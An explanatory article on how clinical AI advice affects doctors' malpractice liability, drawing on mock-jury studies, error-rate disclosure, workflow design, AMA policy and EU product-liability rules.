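Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from an insurer's perspective, warns that following an AI recommendation does not automatically meet the standard of care. A doctor who skips a physical examination because the software indicated it was unnecessary could still be liable.

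It is uncertain how courts will apply these principles. Experts cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) say there are few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and the rest can take years, so there may not be many more precedents soon.

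### When a decision can lead to a lawsuit

A doctor is likely to end up in court only if she follows advice that turns out to be wrong or rejects advice that turns out to be right.

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | The patient benefits and has no reason to sue | The patient may come to harm, and the doctor has to justify relying on the tool |
| Doctor rejects it | The patient may come to harm, and the record contains a correct warning | The doctor prevents harm, and the patient has no reason to sue |

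A doctor who only wanted to avoid losing a lawsuit would compare the legal risk of rejecting the tool's advice with that of following it. Suppose that rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice are equally bad for the patient and always lead to a lawsuit, and that she expects to lose 70% of lawsuits over the first mistake and 50% over the second. If she thinks the tool has a 45% chance of being right about this patient, her chance of losing a lawsuit is 31.5% if she rejects its advice (0.45 × 0.7) and 27.5% if she follows it (0.55 × 0.5). Following the tool is therefore legally safer for her, even though rejecting it is better for the patient.

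Acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real one are seldom equally harmful. The first may only lead to an unnecessary scan, while the second can kill the patient. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives doctors a strong reason to act on an AI's alarms and much less reason to accept its reassurance.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested whether jurors judge doctors more harshly for rejecting correct advice, in a study published in NEJM AI in May 2025. Of their 1,334 American participants, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed lung cancer. In both cases the patient was seriously harmed and a lawsuit followed. Bernstein describes the participants as "everyday people" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

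The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each version.

| Version of the case | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: lung cancer |
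|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it, with its false omission rate (1%) | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it, with its false discovery rate (50%) | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share siding with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13 for the cancer than when she had no AI, so disagreeing with a correct tool made her position worse. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, the share was not clearly different from the share with no AI, which means that agreeing with a mistaken tool gave her little or no protection.

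Bernstein suggests that people may think of AI as "magic" and expect it to get everything right, which could explain some of the extra blame. But some of it may be reasonable. A flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again at a particular scan, so missing the bleed after a flag may show less care than missing it without one. Jurors in the experiment blamed the radiologist more when she dismissed a correct flag, but the experiment can't show whether the extra blame was excessive.

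### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The last two rows of the table show what happened when participants learned the AI's error rate. Half of its flags were false alarms (a false discovery rate of 50%), and 1 in 100 of the scans it cleared contained the abnormality (a false omission rate of 1%).

Both figures helped the radiologist in the bleed case. The share of people siding with the plaintiff fell by 24 points when the AI had flagged the bleed and by 16 when it had missed it. In the cancer case the drops were only about 6 and 7 points, and either could be due to chance, since around 136 people read each version.

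The researchers think that hearing about the AI's imperfections made participants more forgiving of the radiologist's. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI sound very accurate. Participants told the 1% figure may instead have reasoned that if such an accurate tool missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see. That inference is sensible and supports the radiologist's defence.

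The 50% figure is easier to misunderstand. If 5% of all scans show a bleed and half of the AI's flags are correct, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%, which is a strong reason to look carefully. But participants may have heard that the flags were "wrong half the time" and concluded that a flag was no better than a coin toss.

Disclosing a tool's error rate may help or hurt the defence, depending on the rate. A doctor who had dismissed an alert from the first version of Epic's sepsis model could tell jurors that 88% of its alerts were false. But if 95% of a tool's flags were correct, the patient's lawyer could use that figure against a doctor who had dismissed one. The experiment included no figure like that, so it doesn't show that disclosure generally protects doctors.

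### Reading the scan twice

The same group then looked at whether a radiologist's workflow affects how jurors judge her. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2026), 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist saw none. The patient received t-PA, a drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

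Participants judged one of two versions of a malpractice case against a radiologist. In one, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. She reached the same wrong conclusion in both, but 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) after the double reading. The difference, calculated from these counts, is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the plaintiff after a single reading, but the relative increase is 41%.

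The single-reading result is close to the 72.9% from the first experiment, which used the same case. The double-reading result is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, so reading twice may remove most of the extra blame for dismissing a flag. The comparison is rough because those figures come from separate groups of people.

The reason reading twice helped is less clear. The radiologist had overruled the AI, which doesn't fit the idea, reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. Participants may have thought that looking twice was more careful, or they may have given her credit for forming her own opinion before seeing the AI's. The two versions differed in both respects, so separating these explanations would need another group in which the radiologist read the scan twice with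 the AI's result in view both times.

A second reading takes time that a busy radiologist may not have. Bernstein told AJMC (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, 2026) that each practice would have to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. AJMC notes in a separate article that it is also unknown whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Recording a doctor's first reading could even hurt her in a lawsuit. Suppose she sees a bleed, then changes her mind because the AI clears the scan. If the bleed was real, jurors could see from the record that she was right before she followed the tool, and they might find that harder to forgive than an ordinary miss. Radiologists who feared this might stick to their first readings even when the AI gave them good reason to reconsider.

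There is still a good reason to record it, because first readings would give the hospital a measure of her unaided accuracy.

### Advice about a drug dose

An earlier experiment seemed more reassuring for doctors who use AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether most physicians, and a reasonable physician, would have made the same decision in similar circumstances, according to Healthcare IT News.

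When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. This is expected, because accepting it meant giving standard care, which would have helped her defence even without the AI.

When the AI recommended nonstandard treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection, although legal scholars had assumed that this was the safer choice. Perhaps participants gave doctors credit both for standard care and for following the AI. A doctor could get credit for both when the AI recommended the usual dose, but for only one when it recommended an unusual dose.

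Tobia and colleagues concluded that lawsuits were less of a barrier to medical AI than many scholars had feared. They called the jury pool's view "surprisingly favorable" to AI in precision medicine, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. This is compatible with Bernstein's finding that AI could make a radiologist's legal position worse, because the doctor who fared worse in that study had rejected the AI's advice. Both studies suggest that jurors may be harder on a doctor who departs from the AI's advice.

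The studies differ on how much following the AI reduces liability. Accepting standard advice about a dose reduced it, while agreeing with an AI that had missed an abnormality made no clear difference. One possible reason is that a doctor can defend the usual dose as ordinary practice but cannot defend missing a brain bleed that way.

Stremitzer said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm.

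### From a juror's answer to a verdict

In the Bernstein studies, participants who sided with the plaintiff decided only that the radiologist had failed to meet her duty of care. To win damages, a real plaintiff would also have to prove that the mistake caused the harm. Tobia points out in *Jurors may be less likely to find physicians liable for harm* (Lasky, 2021) that many such cases never reach a jury, and that expert testimony matters in those that do. The Bernstein participants read a short description instead of hearing experts for both sides.

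The percentages also describe individuals rather than juries. If panels were made up of twelve people like those in the bleed experiment, each voting independently, a majority would side with the plaintiff on about 56% of panels if there had been no AI, and on about 92% if the radiologist had dismissed a correct flag. The 17-point gap between individuals would become a gap of about 36 points between panels. Real jurors discuss the case and often have to agree unanimously or by a large majority, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than either figure.

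Even cases that never go to trial may be affected, because lawyers settle them partly based on what they think a jury would do. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, compared with $184,000 between 1990 and 2010. If the recent average payment depended on the verdict, a 17-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing would add about $59,000 to the expected cost of the case. The doctor's insurer would normally pay, but she would still have to go through the lawsuit.

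### Do doctors follow tools to protect themselves?

Baird thinks the incentive is strong. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. He and Bernstein worry that radiologists will respond by ordering more scans and follow-up appointments. This would be defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatment mainly to reduce their risk of a lawsuit. It would cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise costs for everyone.

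For the British cancer calculator, for example, NICE's 3% referral threshold implies that referring someone with cancer does about 32 times as much good as an unnecessary referral does harm. If fear of a lawsuit made a GP weigh a missed cancer 50% more heavily, the ratio would rise to about 48 and her threshold would fall to about 2%. Among patients at that new threshold, she would refer 50 people to find one cancer, compared with 33 at the 3% threshold.

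There is very little evidence that doctors use AI this way. The jury experiments measured what lay people thought of a doctor's decision and did not study doctors making decisions. Jurors' attitudes can affect care only if doctors know or guess them, and if the fear of a lawsuit outweighs doctors' other reasons for a decision.

None of the experiments on clinicians' use of advice varied the legal risk, so they don't show how the prospect of a lawsuit affects whether clinicians follow the tool. The GPs in the cancer study responded more to high figures than to low ones, as they would if they were practising defensive medicine, but a GP who cared only about her patients might do the same. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study showed no clear sign of fearing blame, but they were reading old X-rays and nobody could sue them over their readings.

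Fear of lawsuits seems to have a limited effect on whether clinicians respond to alerts. Staff at one major American health system left most of Epic's sepsis alerts unacknowledged, although any ignored alert about a patient who later died could become evidence in a lawsuit. Perhaps staff didn't think about the legal risk, or there were too many alerts for it to make a difference. Radiologists may behave differently, because a flag on a single brain scan is much harder to overlook.

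Researchers could test whether fear of lawsuits causes over-reliance by giving clinicians written cases with a mixture of right and wrong advice from a tool, and telling a randomly chosen half of the clinicians that the law protects doctors who override it. If fear of lawsuits does cause over-reliance, that half should reject more of the wrong advice. They might also reject more of the correct advice, so the test would need to measure both. A law that made doctors reject more advice, whether right or wrong, would not necessarily help patients.

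### Protection for doctors who say no

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also says that when a defective AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

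If the mock jurors' attitudes carry over to real cases, protecting doctors from liability when they reject a tool's advice would usefully reduce their incentive to follow it against their better judgement. But the protection would also cover doctors who rejected correct advice, and they are the ones likely to need it. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. If clinical practice is similar, complete protection would remove a reason to avoid the more common mistake.

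A law protecting doctors who override a tool could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose a tool correctly flags a bleed, the radiologist carelessly dismisses it, and the patient suffers brain damage. The tool worked, so the vendor is not liable for a defect. If the law protected the radiologist completely, the patient would have no claim against either. A narrower law could protect only doctors who had looked at the evidence and had a reasonable ground for disagreeing, but this is close to what the standard of care already requires.

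Such a law would probably lead doctors to write down why they disagreed with the AI. Bizcommunity already advises them to record their reasons whether or not they follow it. These notes would help a court tell a careful decision from a careless one. It would be reasonable to expect a written reason for a flagged brain scan, but much less so for every sepsis alert on a busy ward.

### Keeping the physician responsible

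The argument for leaving responsibility with the physician is that she makes the decision. She can examine the patient, order another test or ignore the software, so she is often the last person who can prevent harm. If she were not liable for a careless decision, she would have less reason to check the tool's output. The public also seems to want a person to review that output. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports polling that found more adults were open to medical AI if a human did the final review. A new California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI.

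The AMA accepts part of this argument. Under a framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, physicians remain ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect their patients' goals and circumstances (TechTarget, *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*).

But liability can only encourage doctors to avoid mistakes they can avoid. The Japanese physicians in Sakamoto and colleagues' study usually failed to notice when the AI's list lacked the correct diagnosis, even though the researchers had asked them to check. The threat of a lawsuit might make a doctor check more often, but it doesn't give her the information she needs to recognise the error.

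People may also blame the doctor for more than she can control. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in 2025 that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. The researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

A separate AMA framework from October 2026 offers a more useful principle, which is to assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). By that test, a radiologist should be accountable for failing to look at a flagged scan, the hospital for setting an alert threshold that overwhelms its staff, and the developer for hiding its tool's poor performance on certain patients.

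### Making developers pay

Contracts can undo that division of responsibility. An indemnification clause can require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, even when the vendor's product was at fault. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's liability framework, which divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, specifically targets these clauses.

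The European Union has gone further towards making developers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the developer was careless. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that companies that build AI into medical devices count as manufacturers under the directive. The directive doesn't replace national negligence law, so a patient may still be able to sue the doctor or hospital.

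A product can give a wrong output without being defective. Suppose an AI with a false omission rate of 1%, as in the Bernstein experiment, clears 1,000 brain scans, ten of which contain a bleed. If the developer disclosed this rate accurately and no better tool was available, it could argue that the product was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. The ten patients might then have to show that the doctor was negligent in relying on the tool, although she had good reason to trust it because it was right about the other 990.

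Developer liability could also affect how often doctors follow the tool. A company that feared lawsuits over missed cases could lower its alert threshold so that the software flagged more patients. The software would miss fewer cases, but more of its flags would be false. Doctors would then have to investigate more false alarms or dismiss more flags, and any dismissed flag that turned out to be correct could be used against them.
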